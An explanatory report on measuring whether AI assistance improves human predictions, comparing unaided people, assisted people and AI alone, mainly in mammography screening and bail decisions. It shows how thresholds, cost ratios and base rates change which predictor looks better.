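# Do AI assistants improve human predictions? Comparing unaided people, assisted people and AI alone, and how the choice of metric changes the answer

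## What is compared when people and AI predict the same cases?

Many decisions depend on a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a scan shows cancer, whether a defendant will miss a court date, or whether a statement is false. A person can make the prediction without help or after seeing an AI system's output for the case, or the AI's output can be used as the prediction with no person involved. Research on whether AI improves human prediction compares these, usually by checking the predictions from each against the truth on the same cases. This report calls the three arrangements the unaided arm, the assisted arm and the AI-alone arm, after the term for groups in a clinical trial.

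*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided radiologists, radiologists assisted by AI, and AI alone. It was a reader study, an experiment in which several clinicians interpret the same set of cases. Seventeen radiologists at the National University Hospital in Singapore read mammograms (breast X-rays) from 500 women and recorded, yes or no, whether they suspected cancer in each. They did this over six weeks without AI, waited a month, and then read the same mammograms in a new order with the output of FxMammo, a commercial system that gives each mammogram a risk score from 0% to 100% and a heatmap of suspicious regions. To assess AI alone, the researchers compared its scores directly with whether each woman had cancer. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 250 of the women. The other 250 had either a biopsy that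 showed a harmless lesion or two years without a diagnosis.

### The four possible results

A case is positive if the event being predicted is present or will happen, here a woman with cancer. All other cases are negative. For a positive case, a yes prediction is a true positive and a no prediction is a false negative, or miss. For a negative case, a yes prediction is a false positive, or false alarm, and a no prediction is a true negative. A confusion matrix is a table that counts these four results.

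The four senior residents in the Singapore study, trainees in their final year, made 2,000 readings in each arm, half of them of women with cancer. The rates that Goh and colleagues published for them work out to these counts:

| | Reader said yes | Reader said no |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer present | True positives: 554 unaided, 641 assisted | False negatives: 446 unaided, 359 assisted |
| Cancer absent | False positives: 33 unaided, 33 assisted | True negatives: 967 unaided, 967 assisted |

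Every rate in common use is a fraction made from those four numbers (TP, FN, FP and TN for short).

| Measure | In words | Fraction | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or true positive rate (TPR) | Share of positive cases that get a yes | TP / (TP + FN) | 55.4% | 64.1% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of positive cases that get a no | FN / (TP + FN) | 44.6% | 35.9% |
| Specificity | Share of negative cases that get a no | TN / (TN + FP) | 96.7% | 96.7% |
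| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of negative cases that get a yes | FP / (TN + FP) | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Flag rate | Share of all cases that get a yes | (TP + FP) / all | 29.4% | 33.7% |
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are positive | (TP + FN) / all | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy | Share of all cases with a correct answer | (TP + TN) / all | 76.1% | 80.4% |

With AI, the senior residents found 87 more cancers per thousand and raised no more false alarms. In breast screening, the flag rate is called the recall rate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, defines it in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) as the percentage of patients, diseased or not, whom the clinic calls back for further assessment.

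The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative cases that are flagged. Readers easily mistake it for the share of flags that are wrong, which depends heavily on the base rate. In the Singapore study, half the women had cancer because the researchers had picked the cases that way. Cancer is much rarer in screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, and its figures for missed cancers and sensitivity imply that about seven or eight women in every thousand had the disease.

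Suppose the senior residents kept exactly the same rates while screening 100,000 women, 800 of them with cancer. Assisted, they would flag about 513 women with cancer and about 3,270 without, so that some six flags in seven would be wrong at an FPR of only 3.3%. Accuracy would behave just as oddly. It is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the base rate:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

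At 8 cancers per thousand women, nearly all the weight falls on specificity. The residents' gain of 4.3 points in accuracy would shrink to 0.07 of a point, though they would still be finding 70 more cancers. Someone who answered no to every mammogram would beat them in both arms, with an accuracy of 99.2%. (The residents' rates would probably not stay put, either. The FDA warns that adding extra diseased cases to a study is likely to change how readers perform.)

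### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

A radiologist who answers yes or no has one sensitivity and one FPR. An AI usually gives each case a score, and someone has to set a threshold, the score at or above which a case counts as a yes. A mammogram that scores 62% is a yes if the threshold is 50% and a no if it is 70%.

An invented example with ten women shows what moving the threshold does. The four women with cancer have scores of 90, 75, 60 and 35, and the six without it have scores of 70, 45, 30, 20, 10 and 5.

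| Threshold | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 25% | 0% |
| 65 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 50% | 17% |
| 50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 75% | 17% |
| 33 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 100% | 33% |
| 0 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 100% | 100% |

Each row is an operating point, the FPR and TPR of a predictor at one threshold. Plotting all such points, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. As the threshold falls from one row to the next, the AI still catches every cancer it caught before and flags at least as many healthy women. The AI itself does not get better or worse between rows, because only the threshold changes. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes all the points in one number, which is 1 for a score that ranks every positive case above every negative one and 0.5 for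 a score that ranks them at random.

So a comparison between a radiologist and an AI generally sets a single point against a whole curve, and someone must choose which point on the curve represents the AI. Goh and colleagues set their reference threshold using the Youden index, which gives the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity (a threshold of 33 in the example above). A hospital more concerned about missed cancers than needless recalls would choose a lower threshold. This choice can change whether the person or the AI is judged the better predictor.

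Researchers can plot curves for people too if they ask for a rating of how suspicious each case looks as well as a yes or no. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* plots curves for four radiologists before and after they saw the AI's interpretation, alongside the curve for the AI's raw scores. The FDA suggests collecting both answers in one sitting, first the yes or no and then a rating consistent with it. It wants sensitivity and specificity to be calculated from the radiologist's explicit decision to recall or not, rather than from a cutoff that an analyst applies to the ratings afterwards. That seems right, because a rating of 60 out of 100 does not show whether the radiologist would have called the woman back.

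The assisted arm involves two thresholds, FxMammo's cut-off and each radiologist's private sense of how much evidence is enough. Goh and colleagues gave the radiologists several possible cut-offs for the score, so that they could trade sensitivity against specificity as they saw fit, and the radiologists still made the final yes-or-no decision.

### Augmentation and synergy

"Does AI help?" can mean either whether people predict better with the AI than without it, or whether people with the AI predict better than either could separately. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call the first augmentation and the second synergy. If unaided people are right in 70% of cases, assisted people in 78% and the AI alone in 82%, there is augmentation but no synergy.

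A person who is right 70% of the time alone can see the answers of an AI that is right 82% of the time and still end up at 78%. Suppose that in 100 cases, both are right on 60, only the AI is right on 22, only the person is right on 10, and both are wrong on 8. The person will normally keep an answer the AI agrees with, so the assisted score depends on the 32 cases where they differ. Always following the AI in those cases would give 22 right answers and a total of 82. A total of 78 means the person chose the right answer in 18 of the 32, slightly more than the 16 expected from flipping a coin. Synergy, which here means beating the AI's 82, requires at least 23. The highest total possible from choosing between the two answers is 92, which is why researchers keep looking for synergy.

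In experiments, people assisted by AI have sometimes done better than the AI alone and sometimes worse. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment that gave people the same kind of AI advice, with an accuracy of 73%, on different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% unaided and 69% assisted, which was still below the AI. When classifying pictures of birds, they scored 81% unaided and 90% assisted, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it, but two tasks are too few to show whether this is true.

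Other writers call synergy complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of error, or loss, L:

L(assisted) < min{ L(unaided), L(AI alone) }

With the invented figures, the errors are 22%, 30% and 18%, which fails the test because 22 is not below 18. Ferrario and colleagues also point out that the test requires little. It is pass or fail, so a gain of a tenth of a point counts the same as a gain of ten, however much extra time and effort the person spends. A poor predictor helped by another poor predictor can pass it and still be wrong nearly half the time.

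Results from mammography resemble the invented example. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, summarises a 2022 Korean reader study in which breast radiologists had an average AUC of 0.813 unaided and 0.884 assisted, while the AI alone had 0.915. General radiologists improved more, from 0.684 to 0.833, but also stayed below the AI.

The Singapore results are more mixed. The senior residents' gains in sensitivity and accuracy were statistically significant. Their AUC also rose, to 0.88 or 0.89 (the abstract and the body of the paper differ), but not significantly, so whether the study found augmentation in this group depends partly on the measure. None of the gains in sensitivity, specificity or accuracy was statistically significant for the consultants, the most experienced group. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.93, higher than that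 of the assisted senior residents. The unaided consultants had an AUC of 0.90, and the AI's lead over them was not statistically significant, although it is described as significant in one sentence of the paper.

### Why measure the AI alone if a person must decide?

In many settings, AI isn't allowed to make the decision alone. A judge has to rule on bail, and a doctor has to sign the report. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation is reasonable to measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, and much research measures only that. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 results from experiments in which people worked with generative AI, but only 171 (under 9%) included a measurement of the AI alone. The rest can show augmentation but not whether there was synergy.

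Leaving out the AI-alone arm hides the reason for a disappointing result. Suppose assisted and unaided people both reach 70%. If the AI alone reaches 60%, the people were probably wise to ignore it, and the remedy is a better AI. If it reaches 90%, they are ignoring good advice, and the remedy is training or a change in how the screen presents the score.

Testing the AI alone is also easy and puts no patient or defendant at risk, because researchers only have to run the AI over the cases and compare its answers with what happened. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) did a version of this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge made every decision and saw a risk-scoring formula's recommendation in a randomly chosen part of the cases. The judge's decision can hide the outcome, a problem that mostly doesn't arise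 with mammograms, but the researchers could still work out limits on how well the formula would have done on its own. It tended to do worse than the judge, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. A companion FDA guidance, on premarket submissions for detection software, also recommends that manufacturers test the software without a clinician and report its sensitivity and false positives at each operating point, even though a clinician will interpret every image in actual use.

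Rules about who must decide can change, too. In Europe, two radiologists ordinarily read each screening mammogram. The Swedish trial compared that standard with a procedure in which AI assigned each mammogram to one reader or two and helped the readers spot cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, at a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. This is good evidence that AI improved the screening programme, but the trial didn't test how AI would have done without a radiologist. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for a system that clears some mammograms as normal with no radiologist looking at them, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). MedTech Dive reports that at least one radiologist must still read all the others. For a woman whose mammogram the system clears, the relevant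 error rate is the AI's own FNR at the threshold Vara has set, which can't be measured by comparing assisted with unaided radiologists.

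## How can the choice of threshold change who looks better?

Suppose people and an AI predict the same 1,000 cases, 200 of them positive. Without help, the people catch 110 of the positive cases and wrongly flag 80 of the negative ones. After seeing the AI's output, they catch 145 and wrongly flag 140. The AI scores every case, and the scores fall into five bands, with the highest in band A.

| Band of AI scores | Positive cases | Negative cases | Share positive |
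|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| B | 50 | 60 | 45% |
| C | 30 | 120 | 20% |
| D | 25 | 200 | 11% |
| E | 15 | 400 | 4% |

The table below compares the two groups of people with the AI at four possible thresholds.

| Predictor | Positives caught | False positives | FNR | FPR | Accuracy | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 110 | 80 | 45% | 10% | 83% | 19% |
| Assisted people | 145 | 140 | 27.5% | 17.5% | 80.5% | 28.5% |
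| AI flagging A | 80 | 20 | 60% | 2.5% | 86% | 10% |
| AI flagging A and B | 130 | 80 | 35% | 10% | 85% | 21% |
| AI flagging A to C | 160 | 200 | 20% | 25% | 76% | 36% |
| AI flagging A to D | 185 | 400 | 7.5% | 50% | 58.5% | 58.5% |

Over the same 1,000 predictions, AI assistance cut missed cases by more than a third, with the FNR falling from 45% to 27.5%, but false alarms rose by three quarters and accuracy fell from 83% to 80.5%. Someone could truthfully cite these results either for or against the AI. The rates alone don't show whether people became better at telling positive cases from negative ones or just readier to say yes.

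The comparison between assisted people and the AI alone changes even more with the threshold. If the AI flags bands A and B, it misses 70 positive cases while the assisted people miss 55, so the people look better on FNR and the AI looks better on FPR. If it also flags band C, it misses only 40, so the AI looks better on FNR and the people look better on FPR. The AI is more accurate than the assisted people at the two stricter thresholds and less accurate at the two looser ones. Its highest accuracy, 86%, is at the threshold where it misses 120 of the 200 positive cases.

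In the table, the AI flagging A and B raises 80 false alarms, the same number as unaided people, but catches 20 more positive cases, so it is better however one weighs the two kinds of error. Setting a threshold so that one rate is equal for both predictors is called rate matching. In most pairs of rows, one predictor misses fewer cases and the other raises fewer false alarms, and more data would not settle which kind of error matters more.

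### How many false positives is a miss worth?

The usual way to settle such a comparison is to put both errors on one scale. The cost ratio, often written β, is the number of false positives that one false negative is judged to be worth. The total cost of a set of predictions, counted in false positives, is then:

cost = FP + β × FN

In the example, assistance adds 60 false positives and removes 35 misses. It helps if 35β is more than 60, meaning that a miss is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a false positive, and hurts if β is lower.

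| Predictor | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 170 | 260 | 530 | 980 |
| Assisted people | 195 | 250 | 415 | 690 |
| AI flagging A | **140** | 260 | 620 | 1,220 |
| AI flagging A and B | 150 | **220** | 430 | 780 |
| AI flagging A to C | 240 | 280 | **400** | 600 |
| AI flagging A to D | 415 | 430 | 475 | **550** |

A different threshold has the lowest cost, shown in bold, in each column. The first column is the number of errors, so ranking predictors by accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, object that they rarely are. In criminal sentencing, accuracy would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. In prostate cancer screening, a miss can lead to death, while a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes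 erectile dysfunction. They also used a language model to record which metrics appeared in 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, and AUC was the most common at the third, which was on health.

A cost ratio also determines where the threshold should be. Take a case with probability p of being positive. Flagging it costs 1 − p on average, because that is the chance of a false positive, and leaving it alone costs βp. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

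p > 1 / (1 + β)

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate kidneys from deceased donors, applies this rule with a β of 0.5. A miss counts half as much as a false positive, so the AI's answer is yes only if its estimated probability is at least two-thirds. In medicine, a miss is more often the worse error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) uses the rule in reverse to work out how a patient weighs the two errors. If a man would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer but not at any lower risk, he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Asking a patient for this threshold is often easier than asking for the ratio directly.

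Band C in the example is 20% positive, so someone with a cost ratio of 4 should be indifferent about flagging it. At that ratio, the total cost is 360 for the AI flagging A and B, the AI flagging A to C, and the assisted people. The AI beats the assisted people at lower ratios if it flags A and B, and at higher ratios if it flags A to C. In this example, an AI whose threshold suits the user's cost ratio is therefore never worse than assisted people, but an AI fixed at either threshold is worse than them at some ratios.

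This comparison is a little unfair to the people, because they are judged at one operating point while the AI is judged at the best of several, chosen after the correct answers are known. In practice someone has to set the threshold beforehand, and the rule for setting it works only if the scores can be read as probabilities (for example, if about 20% of the cases given a score of 20% are positive).

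Vickers and colleagues prefer to express the result as a net benefit, which credits a predictor with its true positives and subtracts its false positives at a discount. With n cases and a threshold probability p<sub>t</sub>:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p<sub>t</sub> / (1 − p<sub>t</sub>)

At a threshold of 20%, a false positive subtracts a quarter of what a true positive adds. Unaided people have a net benefit of 0.110 − 0.080/4 = 0.09, and assisted people have 0.145 − 0.140/4 = 0.11. The difference of 0.02 is equivalent to finding 20 more positive cases per thousand with no extra false positives. Vickers and colleagues also calculate the net benefit of flagging everybody and of flagging nobody. A predictor that can't beat both at a given threshold has no practical use there, however accurate it is. In this example both policies have a net benefit of zero at 20%, so unaided and assisted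 people do better than both.

Some thresholds are set by capacity rather than by weighing errors. Flores and colleagues separate decisions that can be made one at a time from those with a fixed quota, such as giving out intensive care beds. A clinic that can follow up only 210 of the 1,000 cases could follow up every case the AI flags in bands A and B, but not all 285 that the assisted people flag. The assisted people would have to drop 75, and the table doesn't show how well they would choose which ones.

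### What happens when positive cases are rare

When positive cases are rare, most flags can be wrong, as in the screening example that used the Singapore residents' rates. Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flags that are right. In the invented example, where the base rate is 20%, the AI flagging A and B is right on 130 of its 210 flags, a precision of 62%. If the base rate were 2% and the AI kept its FPR of 10% and FNR of 35%, it would catch 13 of the 20 positives in 1,000 cases and wrongly flag 98 of the 980 negatives, a precision of about 12%.

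Its accuracy would rise from 85% to 89.5%, but flagging nobody would now be more accurate, at 98%, up from 80% at the original base rate.

The base rate also changes the answer to whether assistance is worth having. The number of extra false positives for each extra positive case caught is:

(rise in FPR / rise in TPR) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

Assistance raised the FPR by 7.5 points and the TPR by 17.5. At a base rate of 20%, that means 1.7 extra false positives for each extra true positive, as before. At a base rate of 2%, it means 21. The error rates alone don't distinguish these situations, though someone could reasonably want the AI in one and not the other. The AI's best threshold also depends on the base rate. With a cost ratio of 4, band B is well worth flagging at a base rate of 20%, where 45% of its cases are positive. At 2%, only about 6% of them would be positive, and only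 band A would still be worth flagging.

When people flag more cases, precision can fall or rise. It fell in the example, from 58% unaided to 51% assisted. But in a study by the AI company DeepHealth, described in Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI Improve the PPV of Mammography Recalls for General Radiologists?* (2026), general radiologists recalled more women with AI (10.4%) than without it (9.06%), and the share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 3.38% to 3.89%. The AI would look bad if judged only by the recall rate, but good if judged by precision.

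All of this holds the error rates still while the base rate changes, and real populations don't always cooperate. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, looked at COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, using records from Broward County, Florida. Precision, the base rate (p) and the two error rates are tied together by an identity:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − FNR)

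Any three of the four quantities determine the fourth. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. The FPR was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants, and the FNR was 28% and 48%, respectively. From these figures, the identity gives a precision of about 62% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants. A "high risk" label was therefore about equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a Black defendant who would not reoffend was about twice as likely to get one. ProPublica journalists looked at the error rates and reported racial bias, while researchers who defended COMPAS looked at what a given score meant in each group and found none. Chouldechova points out that when base rates differ, an imperfect score can't satisfy both tests. In comparisons of people with AI, an operating point measured in one population may therefore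 not carry over to another, even at the same threshold.

### Radiologists against two thresholds of one AI

A large study of breast screening gives a real case of one AI with two very different results. Iris Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) published it in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in September 2025. They took 26,693 digital mammograms from 2010 to 2019, along with the radiologists' original reports, and used a state cancer registry to find out which women had a breast cancer diagnosis within a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025). Eleven radiologists had read the mammograms without AI. The researchers then ran Transpara, a commercial system, which put 58.2% of the mammograms in a low-risk category, 27.7% in an intermediate one and 14% in an elevated one. Should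 an intermediate result count as a yes? The researchers calculated the results both ways, and AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* gives the figures:

| Measure | Radiologists | AI, elevated risk only | AI, intermediate or elevated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 88.6% | 74.4% | 94.0% |
| Specificity | 93.3% | 86.3% | 58.6% |
| Recall rate | 7.2% | 14.0% | 41.8% |
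| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

If only elevated risk counts as a positive result, the AI misses more cancers than the radiologists and recalls about twice as many women, so it does worse however one weighs missed cancers against unnecessary recalls. If intermediate risk counts too, the AI finds more cancers than the radiologists but would recall more than two in five women. The pattern was similar in the study's 4,824 examinations by tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional picture.

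The coverage emphasized the last row, which gives a negative predictive value of 99.8%. This is the share of "no" answers that are right. But the published rates imply that only about 150 of the 26,693 mammograms came from women with cancer, so answering "no" for every mammogram would give a negative predictive value of about 99.4%.

The same rates can be used to estimate how many times worse a missed cancer must be than a false positive for the looser threshold to be worth using. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) reports 3,625 false positives in the elevated category and 7,365 in the intermediate one, or 10,990 in total. The radiologists' specificity implies about 1,800. At the looser threshold, the AI would have found around eight more cancers than the radiologists but raised some 9,200 more false alarms, so a missed cancer would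 have to be more than about 1,100 times as bad as a false positive. Because this estimate rests on only eight cancers, the true figure could be a good deal higher or lower.

The radiologists in this study also seem to have had an advantage that no choice of threshold would have removed. The AI caught 74.4% of cancers at a 14% recall rate. Raising its threshold to match the radiologists' 7.2% recall rate could not have made it catch more, and the radiologists caught 88.6%. Some of that gap may come from how the researchers defined a cancer. When a radiologist recalled a woman with cancer, the follow-up tests would usually find it, and it entered the registry. A cancer that only the AI flagged counted only if it came to light within the year, and otherwise the flag was recorded as a false positive. Chen and colleagues also point out that the AI could not compare a mammogram with the woman's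 earlier ones.

### Where does a cost ratio come from?

Is one more cancer found worth 1,100 false alarms? Researchers have tried to measure what people think, and the answers are very far apart.

*Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* reports a choice experiment about CT colonography, a scan for bowel cancer. The median patient would give up 85 percentage points of specificity for a 10-point gain in sensitivity, and the median professional would give up 25. At a base rate of 0.2%, that comes to 4,250 extra false positives for each extra cancer detected for patients, and 1,250 for professionals.

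Going from the UCLA radiologists to the AI's looser threshold would give up 34.7 points of specificity for 5.4 points of sensitivity, or about 64 for every 10. The median patient would take that trade, and the median professional would refuse it. But if one carries over the professionals' answer as a count, 1,250 false positives per cancer, they would narrowly accept, because 1,250 is more than 1,100. The reversal comes entirely from the base rate, which was nearly three times as high at UCLA as in the colonography calculation. (Bowel and breast screening also differ in what happens to someone after a false alarm, so neither version should be taken too literally.)

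A much lower figure comes from Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*. They asked 1,018 people in the UK to choose between hypothetical screening programmes that differed in deaths prevented, false positives, false negatives and other outcomes. In the model fitted to these choices, each extra false negative put people off about 11 times as much as each extra false positive. The experiment listed deaths separately, so "false negative" covered only the false reassurance and the possible delay in diagnosis, and the ratio doesn't mean that the British public would trade a cancer for 11 false alarms. One death weighed about as much as 140 false positives. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, summarises an American survey from 2000 in which 63% of people said they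 would accept 500 false positives per life saved, and 37% said they would accept 10,000 or more.

These studies don't support any single cost ratio, even for one disease. It seems more honest to report results over a range and let readers apply the ratio they think is right. Vickers and colleagues do this for prostate biopsies. They guess that most men would want one at a risk between 10% and 40%, which corresponds to cost ratios from 9 down to 1.5, and they show that a statistical model beats both biopsying everyone and biopsying no one across that range. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* takes the same approach with ratios from about 19 down to 2.3. If assisted people do better than unaided people at every ratio that anyone would defend, readers don't need to agree on one. If the winner changes within the range, as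 it does at 1.7 in the invented example, reporting only one metric implicitly favors one group.

### Thresholds in real clinics

The UCLA result depends heavily on the cutoffs between Transpara's categories. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system on past mammograms from 115,973 women in the UK, using a threshold that brought its results much closer to the radiologists'. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. By the same calculation as before, the AI produced about five extra false positives for each extra cancer it detected, which almost anyone would accept.

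The sensitivities are low because Kelly and colleagues followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers found later as misses if the AI or the readers hadn't flagged them. When they counted only cancers that screening had found at the time, the AI's sensitivity was 91.3%. The longer follow-up is fairer to an AI that spots something the radiologists overlooked, but it may also be generous, because the AI gets credit for flagging a cancer diagnosed three years later even though a recall at the time might not have found it.

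Kelly and colleagues then ran the system at 12 screening sites in London without letting it affect care. They had set the thresholds using older data, mostly from 2016. In the first two weeks or so, the AI recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers raised the thresholds, the AI recalled 6.7% and 10%, while the readers recalled 4.7% at both services. Much of the problem in the first weeks was that the thresholds were out of date, so judging the AI on that period alone would have made it look far too likely to flag cancer.

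The mammography machine can have the same effect. In the earlier part of the study, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model from one manufacturer and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* tested an AI on images from three devices and found that giving each device its own threshold cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. Even then, the AI would have sent at least twice as many cases for discussion as the existing programme did, and it performed worse overall than two radiologists reading each mammogram and conferring.

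## How do experiments compare unaided, assisted and AI-alone predictions?

Once someone has seen the AI's answer for a case, they can't make an unaided prediction for it. Researchers therefore collect unaided and assisted predictions from different people, from the same people at different times, or on different cases. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 trials published between January 2023 and June 2026 in which people made repeated decisions with and without an algorithm's help. An AI tool did much of the searching and sorting, and one of the researchers corrected its results by hand.

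| Design | How it works | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | Each person works either with the AI or without it throughout | 124 |
| Crossover | Each person works both ways, in a random order | 65 |
| Mixed cases | Chance determines which cases, or blocks of cases, come with the AI's output | 52 |
| Advice after a first answer | Each person answers alone, then sees the AI's output and can revise | 21 |

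Nearly all of the other 12 trials randomised whole clusters of people. About three quarters of the 274 took place in a laboratory or used written case descriptions, and the rest were in real workplaces.

### Separate groups

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, and people in the unaided group can't learn from the AI because they never see it. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 336 medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China. The trainees attended a one-hour lecture on lung disease and a 25-minute workshop on 10 real cases, and then judged whether the nodules in 30 chest CT scans were benign or malignant. Half had AI in the workshop and, independently, half had it while judging the scans, which gave four groups of 84.

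Randomising people to separate groups requires many participants because people differ in skill. In Wang and Baiocchi's review, trials that randomised people had a median of about 100 participants, compared with about 28 in trials that randomised cases. Trainees and online workers are easy to recruit in such numbers, but experienced radiologists aren't. The Singapore mammography study had 17, and splitting them would have left eight or nine in each group.

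The result also depends on what the control group gets. In the hospital workshop, both groups studied the same cases with the same instructor, but the AI group also saw an outline of each nodule, a probability of cancer and seven measurements. No group got equivalent annotations from a human expert, so any benefit might come from having good annotations, regardless of whether a person or an AI made them.

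### The same people before and after advice

When each person answers a case alone and then revises after seeing the AI's output, differences in skill and in the difficulty of cases drop out of the comparison. Researchers can also measure how far the advice moved each person:

influence = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who goes from 40% to 55% after seeing an AI estimate of 70% has an influence of 0.5.

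This design has two weaknesses. People may stick to an answer they have already given, which would make the advice look less useful than if they had seen it from the start. They also get a second look at the case, and any improvement from that is counted as an effect of the AI. A control group that reconsiders its answers without AI would separate the effect of the second look from the effect of the advice.

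Showing the advice immediately has the opposite risk, anchoring, in which people start from the AI's number and adjust it too little. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, compared the two procedures by asking 531 online workers to predict whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. For 25 of the 40 cases, about half the workers saw a risk tool's estimate along with the description, and the others answered first and then saw it. The two groups performed almost equally well, but the workers who answered first ended up closer to the tool's estimates, which is the reverse of what anchoring would produce. An earlier experiment by Green and Chen found that answering first improved performance, so the effect of the order is still unclear, but it doesn't look large.

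### Crossover reader studies

Reader studies often have each clinician interpret the same cases with and without AI, some weeks apart. This can let a few specialists provide a lot of information. The main worry is that clinicians will remember cases, especially striking ones. The Singapore researchers waited a month and changed the order of the mammograms, which should reduce this problem but can't rule it out.

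All 17 of their radiologists read without AI first, so the measured effect of the AI is mixed with anything else that changed between the two rounds, such as practice with the study's procedure or boredom on a second pass through 500 women's mammograms. Randomising the order, as a true crossover does, cancels the effects of practice and fatigue on average, but not the effect of what people learn from the AI. Readers who start with AI may get better at the task and then do well without it, which would make the AI look less helpful than it is.

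### Randomising cases in the field

In a field trial, the people who normally make the decisions handle real cases and see the AI's output for a randomly chosen subset of them. In the Dane County bail trial, for example, the judge had all the information a judge normally has, including the lawyers' arguments. The decisions had real consequences, but they could also prevent researchers from observing the outcome being predicted.

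Because the same person handles both assisted and unaided cases, the AI can affect the unaided ones too. A judge who notices that the formula weights a defendant's age heavily may start doing the same when the recommendation is hidden. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites if colleagues are likely to influence each other's opinion of the tool, or if they compete for limited resources such as intensive care beds. They also point out that the advice goes to the doctor while the outcome is measured on the patient. If patients do no better, the advice may be poor, or it may be good but presented to the doctor in an unhelpful form.

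### Adding the AI-alone arm

Researchers usually calculate the AI-alone results afterwards from the AI's stored scores. In a field trial, they can do this if the software also records a score for every case in which the decision-maker doesn't see one.

A fair comparison tests the AI and people on the same cases. He and colleagues' system was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83.3%) at a threshold of 50%. In a second experiment, trainees who had used the AI and then worked without it were right 87.7% of the time, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the AI's because it covers only the last 15 scans. Those scans may have been easier, since even trainees who had never had the AI scored 77.8% on them, compared with 67.8% for the equivalent group on all 30 scans in the first experiment.

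The choice of cases also affects how well any result generalizes. A hospital panel picked the 30 scans so that half were malignant and equal numbers were easy, medium and hard. A different mix could have changed the gap between the trainees and the AI. With only 30 scans, one more mistake would have lowered the AI's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

The standard of truth must also be the same, and it shouldn't depend on what the people or the AI predicted. In the study by He and colleagues, a nodule counted as malignant if surgery and laboratory examination had confirmed it, and as benign if it hadn't changed significantly over three years. Keeping the standard independent was harder in the UCLA mammography study, because a radiologist's decision to recall a woman made her cancer more likely to enter the registry.

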